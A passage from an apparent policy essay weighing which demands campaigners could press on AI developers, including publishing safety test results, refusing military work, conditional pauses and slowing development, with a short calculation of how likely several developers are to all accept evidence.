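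Of these demands, publishing safety test results is the most like going cage-free. It costs little, every developer can do it, and campaigners can see whether a company has met the deadline. A good demand would name the tests and specify how soon after a model's release the results must appear. A company could still publish only the flattering results, but evaluators with inside access could confirm that the published results match the internal ones without revealing any secrets. Publication would give customers, staff and legislators specific results to object to, though it would not by itself make a model safer.

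Refusing a type of military work costs a developer more, but the loss is limited. Anthropic lost federal customers over its two restrictions but still went public nine months later in a record share sale. Such a refusal is also hard to sustain, as Google's reversal shows, and a rival can usually do the work instead. A joint refusal by all the developers would keep rivals from taking the work, but it would create a legal problem. A court might treat it like the lawyers' joint refusal of court-appointed work, even though the developers would not be asking for higher fees. Campaigners can more safely ask each company separately to publish its contract terms and to keep the right to withdraw.

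A conditional pause is easy to promise. Lawfare quotes a leading developer as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. That statement has not yet required the developer to do anything, because the condition has not been met and every company can wait for the others. It also doesn't specify which rivals count or what evidence would be enough. Having few companies helps. If each of five developers has a 90 percent chance of accepting the evidence about the others, and they decide independently, all five accept it 59 percent of the time. With ten developers, the figure is 35 percent.

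Amodei now calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposes a slower pace with legal limits on letting AI improve itself. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also says it wants to pace development. Campaigners are therefore more likely to get an agreement to slow down than one to stop. To get either, they could press each developer now to name the rivals it has in mind, say what proof it would accept, and publicly support a law that would bind all of them.
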